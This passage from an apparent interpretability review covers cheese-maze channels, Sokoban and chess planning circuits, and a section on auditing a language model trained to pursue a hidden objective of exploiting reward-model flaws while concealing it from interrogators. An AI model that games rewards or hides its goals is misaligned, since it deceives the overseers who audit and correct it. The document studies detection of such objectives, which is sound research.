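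The researchers replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant any part of the computation that draws the mouse to a target that follows the cheese. Changing where the network registers the cheese is therefore one way to change its motivation. They expected every motivation to break down into simple operations that look like mere bookkeeping on their own. They also pointed out that channels that mark the same cheese affect the mouse differently. Editing channel 88 works much like editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 works only in certain parts of the maze. They therefore thought of each channel as a gate to a slightly different cheese-seeking computation.

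This reply is mostly about how to use the word "motivation". By the same definition, the early filters that detect yellow pixels would also be part of the motivation. The critic answered that the distinction between beliefs and values matters for control, because giving false beliefs to a system that makes complicated plans would not reliably produce a chosen kind of behaviour, whereas changing its values might. The researchers agreed that editing beliefs would not give that kind of control.

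The cheese maze can't show whether the channels that track the cheese encode its location or an attraction to it, because the network uses the cheese's position only to approach it. A better experiment would reward the mouse during training for reaching the cheese in mazes with a blue border and penalise it for touching the cheese in mazes with a red one. The original mazes had only one route between any two squares, so the new ones would need loops to let the mouse go around the cheese. An experimenter could then write a false cheese into the channels. If they encode location, the mouse should approach the false cheese when the border is blue and avoid it when the border is red. If they encode attraction, it should approach in both cases.

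An experimenter should also be able to edit a desire by itself. In a maze with two objects, the right edit would make the mouse pursue one instead of the other, while probes still read both positions correctly. If the experimenter then moved the new target, the mouse should go to its new position without another edit. Brown and Young's two-object mazes would be well suited to this test.

### Language models with a planted objective

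In language models, researchers have mostly studied objectives they put there themselves. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it in what they called an auditing game. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the original training and repeat it in a modified form on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

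The planted objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The model first trained on invented documents claiming that reward models have about fifty such flaws, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Training then reinforced answers that exploited any of these flaws except five. It also taught the model not to reveal what it was doing.

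The model also came to exploit the five omitted flaws, although it had never received a reward for doing so. This is the main behavioural evidence that it had more than a collection of separate habits. Sheshadri and colleagues saw this generalisation when they trained on pairs of better and worse answers, but not when they trained the model only to imitate the better ones. After the final stage of training, their model almost never confessed to an automated interrogator, even one that knew the secret.

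"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" presents attribution graphs for the original model with the hidden objective. One feature in the model responds to text about the invented flaws. It was active on all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant, whatever the topic, but on only one of the same prompts without that format. Training had apparently tied the idea of these flaws to the role of the assistant. Five other features looked related, though some were active in only part of the conversations.

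The researchers then suppressed these features and compared the model's answers.

| Request | Behaviour | Did training reward it? | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | Starts an extra verse about the poem | No | 48% | 12% |
| A list of top law schools | Advises calling the emergency number | No | 42% | 6% |
| The same list | Urges the user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
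| The best soup ingredient, in one word | Answers "Chocolate" | Yes | Top answer | Top answer is "vegetables" |

The features therefore contributed to several unrelated behaviours, including two that training had never rewarded. The reward-model features were only one cause of the soup answer, since most of the support for "Chocolate" came from unconnected, ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs. Training on chocolate had taught the network a direct habit of suggesting it, in addition to the more general mechanism.

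The objection to the cheese channels applies here too. The main feature seems to represent knowledge that reward models have certain flaws. A model trained to avoid exploiting those flaws might need the same feature, and suppressing this knowledge would stop a model from exploiting them, just as suppressing a goal would. The evidence for a goal comes from how the rest of the network uses the feature. It is active in every conversation, and it combines with features for the current topic to promote whatever a reward model would supposedly prefer.

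Sheshadri and colleagues looked for a similar feature in the Llama version, using a sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents. Among the twenty most active features at the start of the assistant's answers, one stood out because it was active where the model exploited a flaw, for instance where it added pointless decimal places or recommended a film. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to text about chemistry and technology, and also to text about machine learning. Someone who didn't already know the secret could easily have overlooked it, and Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team.

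A newer method, from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), describes activations in words. It trains one copy of a language model to turn an activation h into a text z, and a second copy to turn z back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises the squared difference ‖h − ĥ‖², so the text has to preserve what the activation contains. The reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

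Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave these descriptions to automated auditors investigating the model from the auditing game. These auditors found the root cause of the model's odd behaviour more often than auditors with other tools, and could find it without seeing the training data that had produced the behaviour. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, but claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

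### Why a planted goal is easier to find

Researchers who plant an objective know what to look for, so they can recognise the relevant feature and check whether it affects the right behaviours. In the auditing-game model, the invented documents also gave the objective a distinctive vocabulary, and the Anthropic team had included those documents in the data for its feature-finding tool. An objective that arose by itself might have no such vocabulary, and researchers could not be certain they had found it.

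How a behaviour is trained into a model also affects how easily tools can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the methods so that each version of a quirk appeared about equally often in the models' answers. One of their detection tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

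With its help, an automated investigator identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on average. The rate was only 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers, and 10.8% when the researchers had blended the quirk into the model's ordinary preference training, which is closer to how an unplanned tendency would arise. The best results generally required comparing the model with a copy from before it had the quirk. Real models often have no such copy, since there may be no clear moment at which an unwanted goal appeared. The models tested had about a billion weights, so the exact percentages may not carry over to objectives in large models.

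Planting a quirk can also make it harder to detect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more of their original abilities, with a correlation of 0.76 between detection and scores on a test of general knowledge. Crude training can therefore damage a model in ways that hide a behaviour from one tool and expose it to another, so we can't estimate the detection rate for natural quirks simply by lowering the rate for planted ones.

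Researchers have traced some unintended behaviour to its source. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of the model's activations, which suggested that it represented the user as a native speaker of that language. This led them to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The cause was closer to a mistaken belief than to a goal, and the researchers knew where to look because the answers were in the wrong language. They would have no such starting point for a goal that rarely affects the output.

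## How does a network build a plan and act on it?

A network can plan a whole route before its first step by working backward from the goal. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, found this method in a small transformer that traces paths through trees. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes, beginning with a root, and each node branches into at most two children. The input lists the edges (the connections between nodes), then the goal node and the root. The network must output the path from the root to the goal one node at a time, without writing out any reasoning. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

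Suppose the path is 1 → 7 → 9 → 5. At node 1, the network has to choose between two children, and which one leads to 5 depends on the rest of the tree. Going backward from 5 involves no choice, because each node has only one parent. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) makes the same point about transformers that write out their steps, which have to find the path from goal to root before they can give the path from root to goal.

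The transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues studied works backward from the goal within a single forward pass. Its first layer copies the starting node of each edge to the position of its end node, so the position for 5 holds the edge 9 → 5. It also copies the goal to the position where the network outputs the next node. In each later layer, an attention head looks up the edge that ends in the last node reached and copies that edge's starting node. Layer 2 adds 9 and layer 3 adds 7, which is the right first move. With six layers, the network can climb at most five edges this way.

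To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of the head in layer ℓ with its output on a different tree that had the same node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. If the head only supplies that node, the swap should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept nearly all of its performance. For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel, stores the resulting partial paths at positions that hold nothing useful, such as commas, and joins them. Patching those positions had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, little effect at five edges and a large effect beyond that. As a fallback for distant goals, the network also raises the scores of any children that are not dead ends.

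The current move therefore depends on later nodes, so this is look-ahead. But the goal is given in the input and only one path leads to it, so the network has no alternatives to compare. Bush and colleagues consider this a much simpler form of reasoning than the planning they looked for in the puzzle game Sokoban.

### A puzzle with irreversible moves

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto targets. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and an open area of at most 8×8 squares. The player can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In general, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. During training, the network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost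 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

Guez and colleagues introduced the network in 2019 as the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three convolutional layers and runs the full stack three times before each move, which gives it nine layers of computation per move. Each run is called a tick. Every layer keeps 32 channels, which are maps of the board like those in the cheese-maze network. These maps persist from one move to the next, so the network has a memory. Its filters cover 3×3 squares, so one filter can carry information only to a neighbouring square. A final MLP turns the maps into move probabilities and an estimate of future reward. The network has about 1.3 million weights and learned by model-free reinforcement learning.

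The network's behaviour gave the first hints of planning. Researchers can give it "thinking steps" by showing it the opening board several times before letting it move. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and found that six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7 percentage points. Without thinking steps, in the levels it needed them to solve, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early, which could block the way for the other boxes.

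The network also delays on its own. Near the start of a level, the player often walks in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduces the reward by 0.1. Six thinking steps removed about 75% of the circles in the first five moves. The researchers then trained new versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more standing still replaced walking in circles, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training favoured the delay itself, and that most circles are not navigation errors.

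It doesn't show what the network does with the extra time. A reader of *Pacing Outside the Box*, a 2024 post about these results, asked whether the network might use the extra ticks to extract more complicated features from the current board, as a deeper network would, without any search. The number of thinking steps a level required didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it, so if the network searches, it does so differently from A*.

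### Reading the plan and rewriting it

Bush and colleagues examined their own DRC(3,3) for evidence that it meets their three conditions for planning, which are forming plans, evaluating them and acting under their influence. They defined two concepts for every square of the board: the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each can also take the value "never". Neither is visible on the board, because both depend on what the network does later.

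The small probes described earlier read the activations at a single square and far outperformed the baseline on the raw board. Adding the eight surrounding squares helped the baseline considerably but made almost no difference to the probes on activations. The network therefore seems to store its forecast for each square at that square. When the researchers drew the forecasts as arrows, they mostly joined up into routes from particular boxes to particular targets.

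The evidence for evaluation was weaker and consisted largely of examples. In some levels, the arrows first traced an attractive but impossible route, then changed to a longer one that worked. In others, two boxes swapped targets. When the network had to wait five steps at the start, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plan matched its later behaviour better and better. A search would produce these results, but so could a network that gradually improved a single plan without comparing it with another.

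For the third condition, Bush and colleagues tried to make the network take the longer of two routes. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. In each level, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to one square at the start of the long route. Edits to the last layer worked in 98.8% of the player levels and 80.6% of the box levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random vectors of similar size. Edits to the first layer were less reliable for boxes, working in 56.2% of levels, compared with 31.5% for random vectors.

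In the examples shown, the decoded arrows also changed along the rest of the long route, where the researchers had made no edits, so the edits probably did more than raise the score of one move. The network appears to have used a route-finding process that completed a new route once the old one was no longer available.

These levels were simple and handmade. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues made similar edits on difficult standard levels, changing the direction of a box at a single square. The box went where they intended in 49.3% of cases, and at least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82.5%. Many failures seemed to be pushes that would have got the box stuck. The corresponding rates for the player's own direction were only 7.1% and 20.7%. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually went back to a better plan.

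### Channels that store routes

In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then worked out much of the algorithm from the weights. Taufeeque and colleagues published a revised version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, in 2026. They inspected all 96 channels of the network (32 in each of three layers) and sorted them by what a strong activation at a square indicates. To check the labels, they edited the activations on 10,000 moves and counted how often the edits changed what the player did.

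| Channels | Number | What a strong activation at a square indicates | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box on this square will go in the channel's direction | 86.3% |
| Player movement | 10 | The player will leave this square in the channel's direction | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of several directions | – |
| Next action, at the player's square | 4 | The player is here and about to move in the channel's direction | 98.9% |
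| Next action, over the whole board | 4 | The player is about to move in the channel's direction, wherever it is | 99.7% |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the player | – |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear | – |

The next-action channels come just before the output, so their near-perfect scores are unsurprising. Editing the box channels worked slightly better than editing along the earlier box probe's direction (86.3% against 82.5%), but the margins of error overlap. For the player's movement, editing the channels worked much better than editing along the probe's direction (53.2% against 20.7%). The 53.2% is still low, partly because the player channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the researchers had not excluded cases where it was.

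The first three groups in the table make up the 59 path channels. If these channels hold the plan, the network should solve fewer levels when it loses what they have stored from earlier moves. Erasing that memory reduced the number of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The difference isn't due to the number of channels, since erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%. The 10.5% drop means that some useful memory lies outside the path channels.

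The labels are also approximations. A linear formula based on the objects on the board and the network's future moves predicted the box channels with an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.21 using the objects alone. The channels therefore contain information about future moves along with other information.

Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The network handles this with short-term channels for moves within about the next ten steps and long-term channels for moves ten to fifty steps ahead. If one box will cross a square to the right and another will later cross it downwards, the long-term "down" channel is active from early on, while the short-term "right" channel blocks the short-term "down" channel at that square. Once the first box has passed, the block disappears and the later move transfers to the short-term "down" channel.

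### One box and two equally good routes

Taufeeque and colleagues traced the algorithm on a level where a box could reach its target by two equally good routes. The board below is a simplified version, surrounded by walls. The player (P) has to get the box (B) to the target (T), past a block of wall in the middle.

```
P . . . .
. B . . .
. . # # .
. . # # .
. . . . T
```

The box can go down three squares and then right three, or right first and then down. Either way, the player needs nine steps, including the walk around the box at the corner.

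The process begins with filters that detect boxes and targets on the board. Some respond to a box a few squares away and activate the squares ahead of it in a certain direction. On this board, they would mark the squares below the box in the "down" channels and those to its right in the "right" channels. Other filters respond to the target and activate squares extending back from it, opposite to the direction the box would travel. They mark the squares to the left of the target in the "right" channels, because a box there would have to move right to reach it, and the squares above the target in the "down" channels. In the researchers' level, both routes were already visible at the second tick of the first step, and activations for the two directions were similar at the box's square.

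Next, the network lengthens these segments. Filters that connect a path channel to itself copy its activation to the next square, forward from the box and backward from the target. Taufeeque and colleagues call them plan extension kernels (a kernel is the set of weights in a filter). Other kernels connect one direction to another to add turns, such as the one from "down" to "right" at the bottom-left corner. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a segment turns mainly where it can't continue straight. Because these weights encode where a box ends up after a push, the researchers compare them to a transition model, the part of a planning program that predicts the result of each action. The pattern is clear when they average the weights over many channels, but less so in most individual kernels.

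Without a limit, a segment would grow over the target or into the wall. Channels that mark fixed objects, and some of the filters that read the board, prevent this by adding negative values to the path channels at those squares.

The box now has two complete or nearly complete routes, and the player can push it in only one direction. The choice comes from connections between the short-term channels. At each square, every direction reinforces itself and inhibits the others. In the trained network, the average weights are about 0.5 for reinforcement and 0.2 for inhibition. Suppose reinforcement is 0.52 for "down" and 0.50 for "right", and both start with an activation of 1. Leaving out all other inputs and the non-linear steps, one round gives

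down: 0.52 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.32
right: 0.50 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.30

After four rounds, "down" is nearly five times as strong as "right". In the real network, other inputs sustain the activations while non-linear steps sharpen the contrast. "Down" has the slightly stronger self-connection there too, which breaks the tie. The network had settled on a direction at the box's square by the last tick of the second step. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active, so the choice depends on these connections.

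The network still has to turn the box's route into a move for the player. To push the box down, the player must stand above it, so the network copies the "down" activation from the box's square to the square above, in a channel for the player's movement. The player channels have their own extension kernels, which build a walking route from the player to that square. On this board, the route is one step to the right. Next-action channels then combine the player channels with a signal for the player's position to pick out the direction at the player's square. The network takes the maximum over the map, which spreads the result to every square, and the final MLP uses it to output "right".

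After the step, the board shows the player in a different place. The filters that detect the player and the boxes have the opposite sign to the plan at those squares, so they delete the part of the route just completed. The next active move is the push down, and the cycle repeats until the box reaches the target.

### How the network abandons a dead end

If a wall blocked the bottom row of this board, the network would have to reject the lower route, despite its small initial advantage. The same extension kernels make this possible because they carry negative activations as well as positive ones. A segment that reaches a wall gets a negative activation there. The kernels pass it back along the route, square by square, to the last junction, where it weakens the direction that led to the wall enough that the network can choose another.

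Taufeeque and colleagues observed a network abandon a bad branch of its plan on a 20×20 board. A path segment growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight, because straight extension is stronger. It turned at one wall and then hit another. Negative activation from the second wall spread back to the junction, and the other branch took over and met the segment coming from the box. When they made the negative activations at the wall positive, the network never abandoned the bad branch and planned a route through the wall.

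They repeated the edit across 512 levels, in cases where a stored move lost more than half its activation just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Forcing that square positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. Short-term channels also turn negative for other reasons, such as competition between directions, so a lower figure was likely for them.

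The network uses the extra ticks to lengthen routes, remove those that fail and settle conflicts between those that remain. This is in a sense deeper feature extraction, since the network does it all with ordinary convolutions on the current board and its memory, but the convolutions compute a set of candidate routes. That largely answers the suspicion that the extra ticks only extract deeper features.

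### Larger boards and other networks

An explanation based on weights should also predict when the network will fail. The trained network accepts only 10×10 boards (including the outer walls) because of its final MLP, but its convolutional layers can process boards of any size. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the MLP with a much smaller readout, which picked the same action as the original in 77.9% of cases. With this readout, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 levels within the original size. The largest had three to four times the area of the training boards. The network failed on simple zigzag corridors on boards 16×16 or larger, regardless of how many thinking steps it had.

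The reason is that on large boards, activation in the path channels fades as a route gets longer, and beyond 10 to 15 squares it is too weak to extend the route further. As a rough illustration, if every extension multiplied the activation by 0.85, it would fall to 0.20 after 10 squares and 0.02 after 25. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2, without any retraining. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of the level with the dead end, which it had previously solved only at 20×20. In the rough illustration, this raises the multiplier from 0.85 to 1.02. A factor of 1.4 would raise it to 1.19, so activations would grow as they spread. When the researchers tried 1.4 on the real network, its routes got stuck in loops and the other activations became chaotic.

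To test whether the algorithm was an accident of one training run, the researchers examined four more DRC(3,3) networks, each trained from a different random start. An automatic procedure labelled the channels and found an average of about 27 for box movement and 7 for player movement, counting both short-term and long-term channels. All the networks had extension kernels, and most showed clear competition between directions. In the original network, this competition appeared within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps.

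In all five networks, each channel has one location for every square of the board, which suits the task. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence and in a DRC trained on a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

The account of the original network also has gaps. It explains how the network plans a route for a box but not how it switches between boxes, which it sometimes does midway to save steps. Researchers also can't yet explain why small, seemingly irrelevant changes, such as moving the player by one square, can alter which plan the network follows. These gaps are substantial because much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from boxes getting in each other's way.

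### Do the path activations measure value?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path activations act as a value function as well as a plan. They use "value function" to mean the part of a search algorithm that determines which plan to choose once the search ends. The claim has good support in this sense. Stronger activations prevail over weaker ones, negative activations spread back from dead ends, and reversing their sign makes the network keep a route it would otherwise drop.

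In reinforcement learning, however, a value is the expected future reward, and the path activations don't behave like one. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a box route of 7 squares should have a value about 0.6 higher than one of 13 squares, if nothing else differs. The researchers wrote two such routes into the network's memory, each with its last two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which had a higher activation at the target because it approached in a straight line. When the researchers left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter, the network chose the shorter one.

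So the network favours the route that connects first. On an ordinary board this is usually the shortest route, because all routes start growing at the same time and grow one square per operation. The network can therefore prefer short routes without any activation that represents length.

The network does estimate future reward in the value output that training required. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably computes this estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels.

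Their 2024 study had reached a different conclusion. After failing to train a probe to read out the value of each plan, they suggested, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. The later results make that suggestion hard to fully maintain, since two routes can be active together and compete. But the probe's failure would make sense if no single number represents the value of a whole plan. Each square has its own activations, and the winning route emerges from many local competitions. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, their slides for the 2026 conference, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe what they found as "sort of a value function". This is about right, because the activations rank routes by how well they connect, which was a good guide to reward in training.

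### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

The same slides call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for good weights. A mesa-optimizer is a network produced by that search that is itself an optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one used in training.

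This definition requires a system to search for ways to achieve a goal, so behaviour alone is not enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do that. *Pacing Outside the Box* called the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer in 2024, mainly because it improved with thinking time. That was premature, and one commenter in the discussion called the network only "a really good mesa-optimizer candidate".

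The later work makes a much better case that the network searches. The network builds several partial routes, extends them according to the rules of the game, drops those that fail and acts on the one it selects. But it does this for each box separately, and nobody has shown that it compares complete solutions to a level, including the order in which to move the boxes. It may search only through routes for single boxes.

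The case for an explicitly represented objective is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues point to the learned value function, but the path activations score how well a route connects. The rule that a route should end at a target lies in the weights that start segments at targets and stop them there. The network also has channels that mark the targets, but whether these represent a goal is a separate question. The researchers have not found a separate objective that the search uses and that one could replace without changing the rest.

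Even a fairly simple network can count as an optimizer. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier network from the same organisation, FAR AI, that marks every dead end in a maze until only the path between two points remains. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too limited to teach much about more capable mesa-optimizers. The Sokoban network solves a considerably harder problem, but its goals are nearly as restricted, since it can bring boxes to different squares but only to those marked as targets.

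The Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer if a criterion built into the weights of its search counts as an explicitly represented objective. If the objective has to be a separate part that the search refers to, the evidence shows a learned search but not a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the concept because a learned objective can depart from the training objective on unfamiliar inputs, much as the mouse's pursuit of the corner did. The test with two half-built routes is a small example. The network's preference for whichever route connects first went against the training reward only when the researchers wrote a situation into its memory that no ordinary level produces.

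## Does look-ahead inside a chess network decide its move?

The Sokoban network runs its layers several times before each move and keeps half-built routes in memory. The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines, must choose a move in a single forward pass, which turns a chess position into a probability for every legal move. The full engine adds a search program that uses the network to explore many continuations before it moves. Researchers leave this program out to study what the network itself computes, and "Leela" here means the network alone. A bot that used a slightly smaller version of the network, without search, reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on the website Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

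Leela learned by imitating the engine's search. The engine played many games against itself, and for each position, training pushed the network's move probabilities towards each move's share of the search's visits. A network that ran something like a search internally would do well at this, but so might one that had learned many patterns.

Leela is a transformer with 15 layers of 24 attention heads each. It keeps one vector for each of the 64 squares, and every square can attend to every other. Its score for a move depends only on the final vectors of the source square, where the piece stands, and the target square, where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that the network might also store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve.

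### A knight sacrifice, move by move

To test this, they needed positions that are hard to judge without thinking ahead. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, in which only one move keeps the player's advantage. They kept only puzzles where Leela gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50% and a much weaker network, with 390,000 weights, gave none of them more than 10%. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line of play was predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

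In one position, White's only winning move is a knight to g6 (move 1). Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn (move 2). White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate (move 3, counting each player's turn as a move). A rule that only counted pieces would reject move 1 because it loses a knight.

When Leela chooses the knight move, the rook that will later give mate on h4 is still on d4. If the choice depends on that mate, the activations at h4 should matter. Jenner and colleagues patched activations one square at a time, using a corrupted board that differed from the original only at h6. In an early layer, patching h6 had the largest effect, as expected. In the middle layers the largest effect came from h4, and in the late layers from g6, where the network outputs the knight move.

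The same sequence appeared across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the target square of move 3 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the corrupted square and the targets of moves 1 and 3, the largest effect among the remaining 61 squares averaged only 0.55.

Information about the rook's move therefore has to get from h4 to g6. When the researchers patched the output of each attention head, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest effect. It often attends from the target square of move 1 to the target square of move 3. The researchers then set the attention weight between these two squares to zero, one of about 1.5 million such weights in the network. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much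 smaller effect.

Other heads seem to compute what a later move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads that attend along knight moves, 27 along bishop moves and 29 along rook moves. In the example, they would stop the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except to d4, so that the network could still register the move but not its consequences. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, this intervention lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Doing the same in heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect. This is the most specific of their results, because the heads that matter are those for a piece that has not yet reached the square.

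Finally, they trained a probe to find the target of move 3, given the target of move 1. It scores each square y by comparing its vector h_y with the vector h_t at the first target:

Pr(y | t) = softmax_y(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t + c)

Here U and V are learned matrices and c is a learned constant. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. The low accuracy on the random copy shows that the probe doesn't solve the puzzles by itself. The comparison is weak evidence for anything more, because any well-trained chess network would have more informative activations than a random one.

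### Longer lines and rival lines

Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested the same network for look-ahead to later moves and in positions with two good options. Patching the target square of move 5 often affected the first move, and patching the target square of move 7 had a small effect. Probes for move 7 did only slightly better on this network than on a random one, so move 7 is probably close to the limit of its look-ahead.

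The mechanism also depends on which squares the moves go to. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player's next move goes elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. It matters less when all three moves go to different squares. When the same pattern occurs at moves 3, 4 and 5, the head carries information back from move 5. L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more in lines that don't.

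Probes could also decode the opponent's replies from the activations, but patching the squares of those replies had no clear direct effect when those squares differed from the player's own. Jenner and colleagues had found the same for move 2. They suggested that the reply in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move worse.

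To compare lines, Cruz needed puzzles in which Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and predicted with high confidence how both lines would continue. Only about 600 of 4 million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Cruz concluded that the network considers several lines.

The experiment indicates that each continuation raises the score of its own first move, but it doesn't show that the network compares the two lines before the softmax. The log odds of a move A are z_A − ln Σ_{b≠A} e^{z_b}, where z is a move's score, so they rise whenever a serious rival's score falls, even if z_A stays the same. With two moves near 50%, lowering one score by 1 raises the other move's log odds by almost 1.

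Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network and found a similar arrangement. They replaced its attention and MLP layers with sparse features and traced which features influenced each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel, and the important information gradually collected on each move's source and target squares.

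### Checkmates that disappear in the last layers

Leela solves all of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, so those puzzles can't show what happens when look-ahead finds a good move and the network plays another. Sandmann and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer and found many such cases, which they call forgotten puzzles. In these puzzles, the correct move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not at the output.

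In one example, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and mate on the next turn. The table gives the probabilities at several layers. Sandmann and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 14, and layer 14 produces the output.

| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1, check | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
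| Queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

Leela would move the queen to c8, which loses. But when Sandmann and colleagues gave it the position after the capture on f1, its separate output for predicting the result gave Black a 99.8% chance of winning.

To collect more cases, Sandmann and colleagues filtered the Lichess puzzles for difficulty as Jenner and colleagues had, but selected forgotten puzzles instead of solved ones. They also required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, which ensured that it could finish the line. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the same network solved. Four other Leela networks also had forgotten puzzles, but the causal experiments covered only one network.

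In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and 45.6% end in checkmate. The correct first move is usually a check, a capture or both. In 68.3% of cases, Leela instead chose a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

The first row of the table gives a reason to doubt that the network worked out a solution and then forgot it. The capture on f1 already leads at layer 0, long before any plausible look-ahead. Early layers tend to favour captures and middle layers tend to favour checks, so a sacrifice that captures with check could rank first without any look-ahead.

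Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the target of move 3 had a clear effect in 85.9% of the puzzles they could test. Probes found move 3 with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, as before. In the example, this reduced the probability of the capture on f1 from 5.8% to 1.0%.

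These results show that look-ahead supports the correct move, but not that it put the move in first place. A further test of this used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Zeroing the weight in L12H12 removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, while zeroing all the head's other weights did so in 9.8%. A similar weight in another head, L13H3, partly makes up for the loss, and zeroing both weights displaced the correct move in 44.4% of the puzzles.

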